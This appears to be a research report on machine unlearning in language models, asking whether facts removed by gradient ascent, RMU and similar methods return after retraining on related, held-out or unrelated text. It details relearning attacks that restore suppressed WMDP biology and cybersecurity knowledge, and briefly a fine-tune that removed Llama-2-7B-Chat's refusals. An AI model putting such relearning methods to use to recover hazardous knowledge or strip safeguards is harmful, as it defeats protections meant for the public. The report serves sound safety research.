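Zhou tested whether a single fact leaves savings specific to that fact. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, and 576 facts about invented entities, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. The facts covered six relations, each with eight possible answers and twelve entities per answer. Zhou rejected any candidate fact whose answer the model already ranked first, and set aside 192 facts for the final comparison.

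The model learned each fact under one of three histories:

- **LEARNED:** it trained on the fact itself.
- **CONTROL:** it met the entity and the answer separately. It learned a registry code for Myrorak, and it learned that the element of a different entity was zoridium.
- **WRONG:** it learned a false answer, that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Zhou rotated the facts among the histories across training runs, so easy facts could not give one history an advantage. Like Nelson's re-paired numbers and nouns, CONTROL includes all the parts of the fact but not the association between them.

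All versions of the model then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no review of the old ones. After 100 steps, LEARNED had lost most of its advantage over CONTROL. Zhou then retrained a separate copy of the model on each fact, using two sentences that stated it, and tested the copy with different wording.

The main measure was the log-odds of the correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of the seven alternatives. Zhou recorded how far the log-odds had risen after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates and averaged the five values. The average rise was 0.177 nats (natural-log units) larger for LEARNED than for CONTROL, a difference that multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.19. Three runs with different random seeds gave differences of 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and all three 95% confidence intervals excluded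 zero.

Practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element is unlikely to explain on its own why LEARNED was faster. WRONG had the same practice with a false answer, and it gained 0.002 nats less than CONTROL, a negligible difference. Practice can't be ruled out, however, because the false answer may have interfered with the correct one and canceled any benefit. In this three-history version of the experiment, LEARNED again gained more than CONTROL, by 0.170 nats, but the interval excluded zero in only two of the three runs.

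LEARNED also began relearning with a lead of 0.38 to 0.43 nats, more than twice the savings. Zhou's measure subtracts each history's starting level, so this lead does not count directly toward the savings. In the fixed-feature model above, the lead would reduce LEARNED's measured savings, because a smaller error shrinks more slowly. When Zhou compared facts at matched starting levels, the savings rose to between 0.222 and 0.264 nats. These results suggest that features contributed to the savings. But the matched comparison depends on how well the two histories' starting levels overlap, and Zhou does not identify where in the network the savings come from.

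The benefit is small when measured in updates. LEARNED needed about 0.69 fewer updates than CONTROL to reach a 90% probability for the correct answer, which is about 18% of the 3.7 to 4.0 updates that a separate set of never-seen facts required. This saving includes LEARNED's initial lead, so it combines output residue with any benefit from features. It is also imprecise, because Zhou tested the model after two updates and after four and interpolated between them. In one of the three runs, the interval for the saving included zero. LEARNED's advantage had almost vanished after 16 updates.

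The savings barely depended on how long the model had been forgetting. They stayed between 0.177 and 0.211 nats at every checkpoint Zhou tested from step 50 to step 250 of the stream, even though LEARNED's lead shrank and then partly returned. Before any forgetting, the same calculation gives −4.89 nats because LEARNED already answers correctly and has little room to improve. Comparing gains can therefore make a model that still has the knowledge look like a poor learner.

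Zhou's experiment is good evidence that a single association can leave savings, but it doesn't test deliberate unlearning. The model forgot only partly, and it forgot through ordinary continued training, which never directly lowers the probability of the old answers. Zhou tried to force deeper forgetting by training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This reduced LEARNED's lead to about 0.09 nats, but it also ruined the model's ability to predict text, so relearning speed would no longer have been a meaningful measure. The results come from one small model, three seeds and invented facts, which a model may store differently from facts it picks up naturally. Gradient ascent could impair the outputs more or damage the features more, so the 18% figure shouldn't be used to estimate savings after unlearning.

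### Does stronger learning leave more savings?

People forget more slowly when they have practised more, particularly if they spread the practice over time. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, found something similar in an image-recognition network. They taught it ten yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contained a red object. Each time they added a task, they retrained the network on all the tasks so far until it reached 95% accuracy.

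The amount of retraining an old task needed fell roughly as a power law of the number of times the network had trained on it, so each doubling of that number reduced the retraining by about the same proportion. The network also forgot well-practised tasks more slowly. But after the second task, it also learned each new task faster than the one before, so general improvement probably accounts for some of the reduction in retraining.

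There is evidence that the way a language model first learns a fact affects how hard the fact is to remove. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on facts about fictitious people and then made them unlearn some of those facts (the forget set). They used gradient ascent and *task vectors*, a method that trains a copy of the model intensively on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model.

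When the models had learned the forget-set facts from three paraphrases instead of one sentence, unlearning did more damage to other facts for the same amount of forgetting. Paraphrasing only the facts to be kept had the opposite effect. Unlearning also worked better when every fact had paraphrases than when none did. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases give the model's knowledge more structure, which makes it easier to remove one part and leave the rest.

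The surrounding text made a larger difference. When the models had learned facts from paragraphs that mixed several together, trying to remove one usually damaged the facts to be kept at about the same rate as the one being removed. Facts were easier to remove when each had its own sentence within the paragraph, or when all the facts in a paragraph were unlearned together.

Wu and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention, not the speed of relearning, so their results don't show that stronger learning leaves more savings. More of a well-learned fact might remain after a developer suppresses it, but suppressing it might also take harsher training, which could destroy more of what would have helped the model relearn it. Three paraphrases may also give the model more practice than one sentence, so the comparison doesn't separate the amount of training from its variety.

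As the model in O'Neill's experiment learned new facts, the earlier facts it had learned from varied examples kept more of their gain in log-probability than those it had learned from repeated statements. Only three of the varied-example facts later failed every question. By the derivation above, facts that keep more of their gain should have a larger head start in relearning, but here too the forgetting came from ordinary training.

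An extension of Zhou's design could test this directly. An experimenter would teach a model some facts with one statement each and others with several, then make it unlearn both groups until the correct answers were equally unlikely. Retraining each group alongside its own CONTROL facts would show whether the better-learned group had larger savings.

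## Does retraining on some unlearned facts restore facts that were not shown?

For most of the unlearning methods tested, retraining on some forgotten facts also brings back answers that the retraining data do not contain. Retraining on unrelated text can do this too. But few of the experiments include a never-trained control, and in several experiments retraining may mainly have restored the model's ability to answer in the expected form. One recent method resists such retraining almost completely.

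### Deeb and Roger's test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment that matches the second prediction closely. They begin with facts that a model knows and that give no clue to one another. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, does not help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. The experiment has four steps:

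1. Split the facts at random into a large set, T, and a small set, V.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on T alone.
4. Test it on V.

If unlearning has erased the facts, the model has no source for the answers to V. If it has only suppressed them, retraining on T may lift the suppression from V as well. The retraining never includes V's answers, so Deeb and Roger could retrain at length without teaching them to the model.

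Their definition of removal is strict. If unlearning has removed the year the World Health Organization was founded, it should be impossible to tell from the final weights whether it was 1948 or 1949. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, Y the answer, and I mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. High accuracy on V shows that the weights still contain the information. Accuracy near chance is weaker evidence of removal, since a different attack might do better.

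Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and four-option multiple-choice questions. Three of the question sets covered facts from *pretraining*, the model's original training on a large body of text: Years (the dates of twentieth-century events), MMLU (a broad academic exam) and a version of WMDP (hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity) without near-duplicate questions. The fourth, Random Birthdays, gave randomly generated names random years of birth, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on it. In each run, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

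They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain-set term. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the model's internal activations on forget-set text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. All three used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. The main results come from models whose accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

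Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

| Source of the facts | Gradient difference | RMU | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Years, MMLU, WMDP) | over 88% | over 88% | over 88% |
| Fine-tuning (Random Birthdays) | under 35% | high | under 35% |

The often-quoted 88% is therefore a lower bound across all the pretrained sets and methods. Training on wrong answers initially reduced accuracy less, so its high recovery rate is less informative. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. On Years, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, the level of guessing, but retraining on T still produced high accuracy on V.

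The recovery rate makes the return look somewhat more complete than it is, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining. A recovery rate of 88% then means the unlearned model scores 61.6%, but guessing would give a recovery rate of 36%. The unlearned model has regained (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25), or about 81%, of the original's advantage over guessing.

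There was no never-trained control for the pretrained facts, which would have required another Llama trained without them. Comparing the unlearned model with the original controls for any general benefit of practising on T, but does not show how well a model without the facts would guess. Guessing should be hard on Years, at least. For example, the options for Juan Carlos's accession were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, and general knowledge of Spanish history would not be enough to choose between them.

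Retraining on T could have restored only the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. In that case, the model must still have held the facts in V, because without them it would score about 25%. The improvement would still count as recovery, since it depends on earlier learning, but it would mean that unlearning had blocked a way of answering that the model used for all the facts and had left the facts themselves intact.

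### Facts added by fine-tuning

Random Birthdays did have a control model that had never seen any of the birthdays. After Deeb and Roger trained it on T, its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. The models unlearned with gradient difference or wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%, so their accuracy on V must also have been below 35%. Retraining on T therefore restored hardly any of their knowledge of V.

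Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make those changes easy to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model facts in order to remove them will make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. Their evidence comes from a single fine-tuned dataset, and the result depended on its details. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave some names two different birthdays, and with that version retraining did bring the information back.

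Fine-tuned facts can also return. In a second experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays to 98% accuracy, changing only the first half of its layers. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the knowledge in the first half intact. Afterward, accuracy was 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on others the model was supposed to keep. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%.

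This is the clearest recovery in the study. The result is far above the 31.2% that the never-trained model reached on the same kind of question. The model had also kept answering such questions about other people, so forgetting the format can't explain the gap. But the experiment guaranteed that the knowledge would survive, so it shows that the test can detect suppression, even when a model has to withhold some birthdays and still give others, but not how often ordinary unlearning leaves facts intact.

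### Related text and a pair of names

In one experiment in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with a model that had memorized an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned it by gradient ascent or a similar method. After they retrained the model on general facts about the books' main characters, it could again reproduce parts of the excerpt word for word. This is hard to explain as generalization, because those facts don't supply the novel's exact wording.

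Their experiment on hazardous knowledge is harder to interpret. They made Zephyr-7B, another open model, unlearn the WMDP material, and then retrained it on general background passages that were written from public articles and contained no direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. In a version that trained only a small set of added weights, the average grade fell from 5.92 to 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent and rose to 5.2 after retraining. But the unlearned model often produced broken fragments, and the grades measured the quality and relevance of an answer, so a model that had regained only fluent English and some general biology would also have scored higher.

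Hu and colleagues built a simpler case to see why related text works. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long lists of common English first names until it could continue the lists from memory. Some lists repeated the pair "Anthony Mark" several times. They then made the model unlearn those lists until it never produced the pair. Next, they retrained it on the lists, each cut off at "Anthony" so that the model never saw "Mark" during retraining. They tested it on 100 new prompts, each a shuffled string of names ending in "Anthony", and counted how often it produced the pair.

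The result depended on how often the pair "Anthony Mark" had appeared in the original training. After 17 steps of retraining, the pair returned for all the prompts if it had appeared seven times, for 97% if five times, for 23% if three times and for none if only once. Gradient ascent had lowered the probabilities of both names together, and retraining on "Anthony" alone raised the model's probability for "Anthony" and for "Mark" after "Anthony".

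The single-appearance condition works much like a never-trained control. If the retraining text alone had led the model to guess "Mark", or had taught it to continue lists of names, the pair should have returned in that condition too. The steep rise with repetition suggests recovery instead. However, the model recovered the second half of a phrase after practice on the first half, which is quite different from recovering one fact after practice on a separate fact.

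In a test with more natural material, Hu and colleagues made a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn the invented authors in TOFU, then retrained it on questions that left out one book by each author. The model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after more unlearning. Retraining beyond 40 steps lowered the success rate, much as we would expect from Hinton and Plaut's geometric argument.

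### Shared topic or shared wording?

Hu and colleagues concluded that retraining works best when its text is closely related to what the model has forgotten. Yoon and colleagues argue that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. They first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark in which the retraining texts closest in topic had restored the most. BLUR's texts differed in length, so some models had received more updates than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of updates and took the best score along the way, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text, restored about as much as passages about him. However, the score measured word overlap with the original model's answers, which can rise merely because a damaged model becomes fluent again.

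Their main experiment, on TOFU, avoids this difficulty. Each forgotten item gave a few details about an author, such as a birth in Kuwait City in 1956, and asked for the author's full name. An answer counted only if it contained the exact name. The experiment compared two retraining sets. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions that asked for full names in nearly the same words, but about different authors that the model had never unlearned. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how few single-character changes turn one sentence into another. The questions about other authors' names averaged 0.45, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

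In one set of runs, retraining on other authors' names brought back 20% of the forgotten names after 11 steps and 80% after 23, then 70% at later checkpoints. Retraining on statements about the same authors brought back none, even after 47 steps, although those statements often contained the names being tested, as in one saying where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The same ordering held for the unlearning methods gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and SCRUB.

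As a control, Yoon and colleagues also gave both retraining sets to a model that had learned only the other 190 authors. It produced none of the forgotten names at any checkpoint, so by Atkins and Murre's distinction, the return of the names was recovery, not generalization. Their return also shows that facts added by fine-tuning can come back after ordinary gradient ascent, although most of the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study did not.

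In another test, Yoon and colleagues gave the unlearned model the question and the opening of the answer, up to where the name should begin. Without any retraining, the model supplied about 90% of the names. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is", which many of the answers shared, and retraining on other authors restored it. So in this experiment retraining probably did restore little more than the answer format, which was enough because the model could still produce most of the names.

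If a shared phrase causes the problem, unlearning with more varied wording should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set, then repeated the unlearning with them. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on other authors' names restored nothing, and supplying the opening of the answer no longer recovered it either. However, the retraining questions kept the old wording, so they no longer resembled the questions used for unlearning. A more varied retraining set might have recovered more.

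Two further tests used knowledge from pretraining. On ten Harry Potter questions, retraining on matching questions about other fictional worlds ("What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?") restored far more performance than retraining on a passage about Harry Potter that answered five of the ten. But the grades for how well each response answered the question sometimes rose above those of the original model, so practice at answering trivia must have improved the answers in ways unrelated to recovery.

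The other test from the previous section compared retraining on text modeled on an unlearned biochemistry article with retraining on text modeled on the test questions. The article-like text worked better, which is evidence against the idea that retraining only teaches a model the format of the test. Yoon and colleagues made this text by replacing the article's key terms with absurd ones, so that enzymes became "caravans". But they kept the name of the main enzyme, ACE, so the text still shared some of the article's topic as well as its sentences.

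Shared wording probably doesn't fully explain the recovery. Deeb and Roger had models unlearn plain sentences, then retrained them on multiple-choice questions, which look quite different, and pretrained facts still returned. They also retrained for much longer, with six passes over hundreds of questions, which may have undone kinds of suppression that a few dozen steps would leave in place.

### Retraining on unrelated text

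Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, retrained unlearned models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. They tested two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, and two unlearning methods. One was RMU. The other, LLMU, used gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's ordinary predictions close to the original's. After 1,000 steps of retraining, accuracy was close to its original level in every case, and often 100 steps were enough. These are the results on the biology questions of WMDP:

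| Model and method | Original | Unlearned | Unlearned, counting only answered questions | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 68.9% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 39.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 59.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% | 72.0% |

A model that guessed among four options would score about 25%, so scores of 3% to 19% mean that the unlearned models often gave no valid answer. When the LLMU models did answer, they were nearly as accurate as the originals or even slightly better. For them, retraining may have restored little beyond the habit of answering. The RMU models were much closer to guessing even when they answered, so retraining must have done more for them. (The questions that a model answers may be easier than the rest, which makes this comparison rough.)

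Doshi and Stickland did not test a control model that had never been trained on the forgotten material. 100 steps of training on general web text are unlikely to teach a model the answers to specialized questions, but such a control could still answer some of them from general knowledge of biology. Part of the final accuracy may therefore come from generalization, and the data do not show how much.

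Harvey and Stone's small network also improved after unrelated training, but less reliably and often only briefly. The recovery in language models was nearly complete and still present after 1,000 steps. Harvey and Stone used random pairs that their network had never learned, whereas the language models were trained on web pages, which resemble much of what they see in pretraining. This difference is probably important, because training on web pages moves the weights toward a state that included the forgotten knowledge. That makes the language model experiment more like Hinton and Plaut's retraining on some of the old associations.

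Part of the effect may also be general repair. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 7.9 for the original Zephyr on OpenWebText and about 2 billion after LLMU had removed a broad set of biology articles. A model in that state has lost ordinary English along with the biology, so training on ordinary English will help it with nearly everything. Hu and colleagues' test with gibberish is closer to Harvey and Stone's design, and its effect was small. Retraining on gibberish brought "Anthony Mark" back for 9% of the prompts, up from zero, while retraining on English text ending in "Anthony" brought it back for all of them.

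### A method that resists

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest contrary evidence in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget-set questions while matching the original model's predictions elsewhere. They tested it on Llama-3.2-3B with 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. The model had learned these facts in pretraining. A question counted as correct if the model correctly answered at least one of many paraphrases, and the original model scored 76% by this generous standard.

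Singh and colleagues retrained the unlearned models either on 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the five topics or on the retain set, which covered neighboring topics such as other volcanic eruptions. The table shows the share of questions targeted for unlearning that models remembered after 400 steps of unlearning and again after retraining. KL-Div also trains toward a fixed refusal, but with a different loss.

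| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After unrelated questions | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

JensUn resisted retraining only after enough unlearning steps. With 200 steps instead of 400, retraining on the retain set brought its score back up to 23%. Singh and colleagues describe NPO+SAM, a version of negative preference optimization designed to resist relearning, as still susceptible to this kind of retraining. Its score rose from 15% to 58%.

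They then tested JensUn using a method much like Deeb and Roger's. They retrained the model on the unlearned questions for two of the five topics and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 of the 60 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In a separate experiment on the Salem topic, they retrained the model on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 questions. It then correctly answered none of the other 18, one of the other 15 and one of the other 10, respectively.

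Without a never-trained control, even the 9 answers out of 60 may not be recovery, since a model that gets many attempts at each question will sometimes guess correctly. The JensUn scores help interpret the others because all the models in the table trained on the same general-knowledge questions. JensUn's 3% suggests that those questions taught the models almost nothing about the forgotten topics, so gradient difference's 48% is probably recovery. The comparison is imperfect because a model trained to say "No idea" may answer fewer questions than one that never learned the facts.

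The small gains in RMU models seem to contradict Doshi and Stickland, who saw such models recover almost fully. The test format may explain the difference, since Doshi and Stickland used multiple-choice questions, while Singh and colleagues required the model to produce the answer itself. Hu and colleagues found the same difference within one study, where a retrained RMU model did well on multiple-choice questions but could not complete sentences.

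JensUn's resistance does not yet prove erasure. Two topics provide about 40 questions for retraining, far fewer than the 628 in Deeb and Roger's T, and Singh and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion weights. Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that their method would miss facts that unlearning had hidden in separate parts of the network, because retraining on T would not uncover V. The model would therefore do badly on the held-out questions whether JensUn had erased the facts or displaced each one separately.

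## Why do unshown facts return in a network with so many spare weights?

Stone and Jupp's formula, n₂/n, implies that large language models should hardly recover unshown facts. If random forgetting disturbs a network with a million weights, and the network then relearns ten facts, the squared error on every other forgotten fact should fall by 10/1,000,000, or 0.001%. Yet when Deeb and Roger retrained a model with 8 billion weights on a few hundred facts, it regained most of its accuracy on the pretrained facts they had left out.

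The formula assumes that the inputs for different facts are unrelated and that forgetting is equally likely to move the weights in any direction. These assumptions may not hold for language models. If facts share part of their input, and forgetting moves many of them the same way, retraining a few facts can bring back many others, however many weights the network has.

### A linear example with overlapping facts

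The calculation below is original to this report. It keeps Stone and Jupp's linear network with one output but lets the facts overlap. The input for fact i is

kᵢ = √a · u + √(1 − a) · eᵢ

Here u is a direction that all the facts share, eᵢ is a direction that belongs only to fact i, and a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the input that the facts have in common. These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. u can represent the wording that many questions share, and eᵢ the name that only one of them mentions.

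Forgetting moves the weights, so that the output for fact i is wrong by rᵢ. The network then retrains on m of the facts until their errors are zero. Gradient descent can only add multiples of the retrained inputs to the weights. Let bⱼ be the multiple of kⱼ that it adds, and B the sum of all m multiples. Each input has a dot product of 1 with itself and of a with any other input, so the output for retrained fact j changes by (1 − a)bⱼ + aB. This has to equal −rⱼ. Adding up the m equations gives (1 − a + am)B = −R, where R is the sum of the errors on the retrained facts. The output for an unshown fact changes by aB, so its error goes from r₀ to

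r₀ − aR / (1 − a + am)

The number of weights does not appear in this formula. Recovery depends on how much the inputs overlap, and on whether the errors on the retrained facts point the same way as the error on the unshown one. That in turn depends on how forgetting moved the weights:

- *Random displacement.* If every direction is equally likely, any two errors have a correlation of a. Retraining removes a share a²m / (am + 1 − a) of the unshown fact's expected squared error.
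- *Shared displacement.* If the weights move only along u, every fact has the same error. Retraining leaves (1 − a) / (1 − a + am) of that error on the unshown fact.
- *Fact-specific displacement.* If the weights move along each fact's own eᵢ, by amounts that vary randomly in sign, R has nothing to do with r₀. Subtracting a multiple of it only adds noise, so nothing recovers.

The table gives the expected squared error left on an unshown fact when a = 0.5, as a share of its value before retraining.

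| Displacement | 1 fact retrained | 10 facts retrained | 100 facts retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 55% | 50.5% |
| Shared | 25% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Fact-specific | 125% | 108% | 101% |

With ten retrained facts, random displacement gives a recovery of 45%, whereas n₂/n would give 0.001% in a network of a million weights. After a shared displacement, only 9% of the error remains, or 0.8% of the squared error. Recovery from random displacement cannot exceed a, because part of the damage lies along the unshown fact's own direction, and retraining on other facts does not repair that part.

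The example also fits Hinton and Plaut's result for inputs of 0s and 1s. When each input unit is on half the time, half of an input's squared length on average lies along the direction in which all units are on together. This corresponds to a = 0.5, and for one retrained fact the formula for random displacement gives a² = 0.25, the transfer that they calculated for networks of any size. Inputs that average zero have no such common direction and overlap only by chance, hence their much smaller transfer. (The example leaves out chance overlaps by putting all the eᵢ at exact right angles.)

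A never-trained control would not improve in the same way. Retraining would teach it the m answers, and it would answer the unshown question, through u, with a blend of them. If the answers are independent of one another, the blend is no better than a guess. The unlearned network does better because its weights along e₀ still hold the old answer.

The result for fact-specific displacement depends on the random signs. If forgetting lowered every output by the same amount, the errors would be the same, and retraining would correct them through u even if each fact had moved along its own eᵢ. But a language model has a separate output for every word in its vocabulary. Lowering "Canberra" after one question and "1980" after another produces different errors, and practising one answer does not directly raise the other.

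### A skill lost in 150 steps

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a performance loss in language models that looks much like a shared displacement. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and then trained it to answer questions about the same people. When they next trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

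They then took copies of the model from different points in this training, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training on the new people still scored 96%. To count towards these scores, the whole answer had to match, whereas the 10% counted only the first token. Zheng and colleagues call such a loss *spurious forgetting* and attribute it to a decline in "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task.

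The weight changes fit this account. In the first 150 steps, the weights moved within nearly the same set of directions as when the model first learned to answer questions. Later steps, in which the model learned about the new people, moved them in quite different directions, particularly in the bottom layers (those nearest the input). When Zheng and colleagues kept the bottom layers fixed, accuracy on the old questions after the new training rose from 11% to 44%. No other technique they tried, except reviewing old data, got above 22%.

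Another of their examples is less convincing as evidence of stored knowledge. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, stopped refusing them after training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity. Training on ten examples of refusals then brought its safety score back from 0% to about 99%. But a model without safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples. Without such a model as a control, we can't rule out that Llama-2-7B-Chat simply generalized from the ten refusals.

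In the biography experiment, the old and new tasks used the same kinds of questions about people, so it is not obvious why learning one should disrupt the other.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues, in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation based on the answers. They trained a small transformer on the biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves and drew all of group A's answers from one half and all of group B's from the other. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half, without showing it the old facts again.

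Recall of A dropped sharply, partly recovered even though A never appeared again, and then slowly declined. In one version of the model, it fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93%, and later declined to 75%. Recall of B barely changed during the initial drop. When the new answers came from both halves, the model forgot the old facts slowly and still recalled 94% of them after 1,000 steps.

In a simpler version with only attention layers, recall of A fell to 12%. Among the answers in A's half, the model still ranked the right one first for 86% of the facts. The model had shifted toward answers in B's half, but it still mostly distinguished A's answers from one another.

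To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a minimal network with inputs of the same form as those in the worked example. The network reproduced the collapse, recovery and erosion only when three conditions held.

Unshown facts could return only if the inputs overlapped. A training step on a new fact changes the network's internal state for that fact and for every fact with a similar input. In each state's change, the shared part of the new facts' errors is weighted by a, while the error specific to that state's own fact is weighted by one divided by the number of new facts. With a = 0.5 and 128 new facts, those weights are 0.5 and about 0.008. The network therefore learns what the new facts have in common long before it learns the individual facts.

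The new answers also had to be concentrated in one half. At first the network spreads its guesses for the new facts over both halves, so the errors all push probability toward the half with the new answers. The old facts get the same push. When the new answers came from both halves, the old states still moved together, but the push toward B's half was only a tenth as strong.

The old facts recovered only with *normalization*, a step in transformers that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. As the shared part of a state grows, normalization shrinks the part that is specific to the fact. This helps with the new facts at first, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, their specific parts point to the right answers, and a large shared part weakens those answers. Training then reduces the shared part for new and old facts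 alike, and the old answers come back.

Nothing corrects fact-specific changes in this way. They vary in sign from one old fact to the next, as in the last row of the table above, and they keep accumulating. At the low point in the minimal network, removing only the shared part of the weight change raised recall of A from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised it from 55% to only 91%, and erosion accounted for the remaining 9 points.

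Palit and colleagues also tested whether reviewing some old facts helps the others. They added 16 of A's 128 facts to the training on new facts and measured recall of the remaining 112. At the low point, recall was 50% with review and 17% without it, but by the end the difference was only 62% to 54%. Reviewing some facts therefore countered much of the shared displacement that caused the collapse, but little of the erosion.

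### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

The small transformer met these conditions by design. To see whether the same thing happens in a model trained on ordinary text, Palit and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts about manufacturers, headquarters and similar topics, and the model recalled 87% of them at the start. They then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers differed from all the old ones. One set of runs used facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages, and another used facts about real products and the companies that make them.

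Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The largest part is the top singular component. A push that all the new facts share should make up most of this component early in training. Palit and colleagues removed the top component from the change in each of 112 weight matrices and tested the edited model without retraining. For comparison, they removed a random component of the same size.

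| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | After removing the top component | After removing a random component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The removed component held only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change, yet it accounted for most of the lost recall. Removing it also reduced recall of the new facts at step 400, from 90% to 40% for the invented people and from 100% to 66% for the products. When the unedited model had reached 66% on the products, it recalled 72% of the old facts, compared with 79% for the edited model at the same level, so the edit probably did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training.

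With invented people, recall of the old facts partly recovered during training. With real products, it kept falling, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues think this is because the type of product gives a clue to its maker, as a car suggests a carmaker. The shared direction keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, so training doesn't remove it. The old facts then stay hidden, but the edit shows that most are still in the weights. The two sets of new facts differ in other ways too, and the result comes from a single pretrained model.

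### Does deliberate unlearning work the same way?

Palit and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, as did Zheng and colleagues. Neither group made a model unlearn chosen facts. Gradient ascent and similar methods may hide facts through the same kind of shared displacement, but this is only a hypothesis.

Some existing results fit this explanation. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, restoring one stock phrase brought back names that the retraining had left out. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them. The first few directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning by gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along these dominant directions. Relearning often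 reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor directions. Other unlearning methods produced the same pattern.

Their simplified theory predicts that relearning for T steps reverses about 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would take a hundred times as many steps to restore.

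Many facts use a dominant direction, but unlearning could still push some of them one way along it and some the other, so it is not quite the same as a shared displacement. The average activation is a closer counterpart of u in the worked example, because all the forget-set text shares it.

Xiao and colleagues then tested whether steering unlearning away from these directions makes it last longer. They took a method that disrupts the activations and trained it with three different objectives. One ignored the average and the top components, one ignored the same number of middle-ranking components, and one ignored the same number of random directions. They measured recovery with Deeb and Roger's test. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining. Guessing would score 25%.

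| Directions ignored during unlearning | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Average and top components | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Middle components | 19.6% → 36.9% | 22.5% → 29.3% |
| Random directions | 19.9% → 37.6% | 21.6% → 29.7% |

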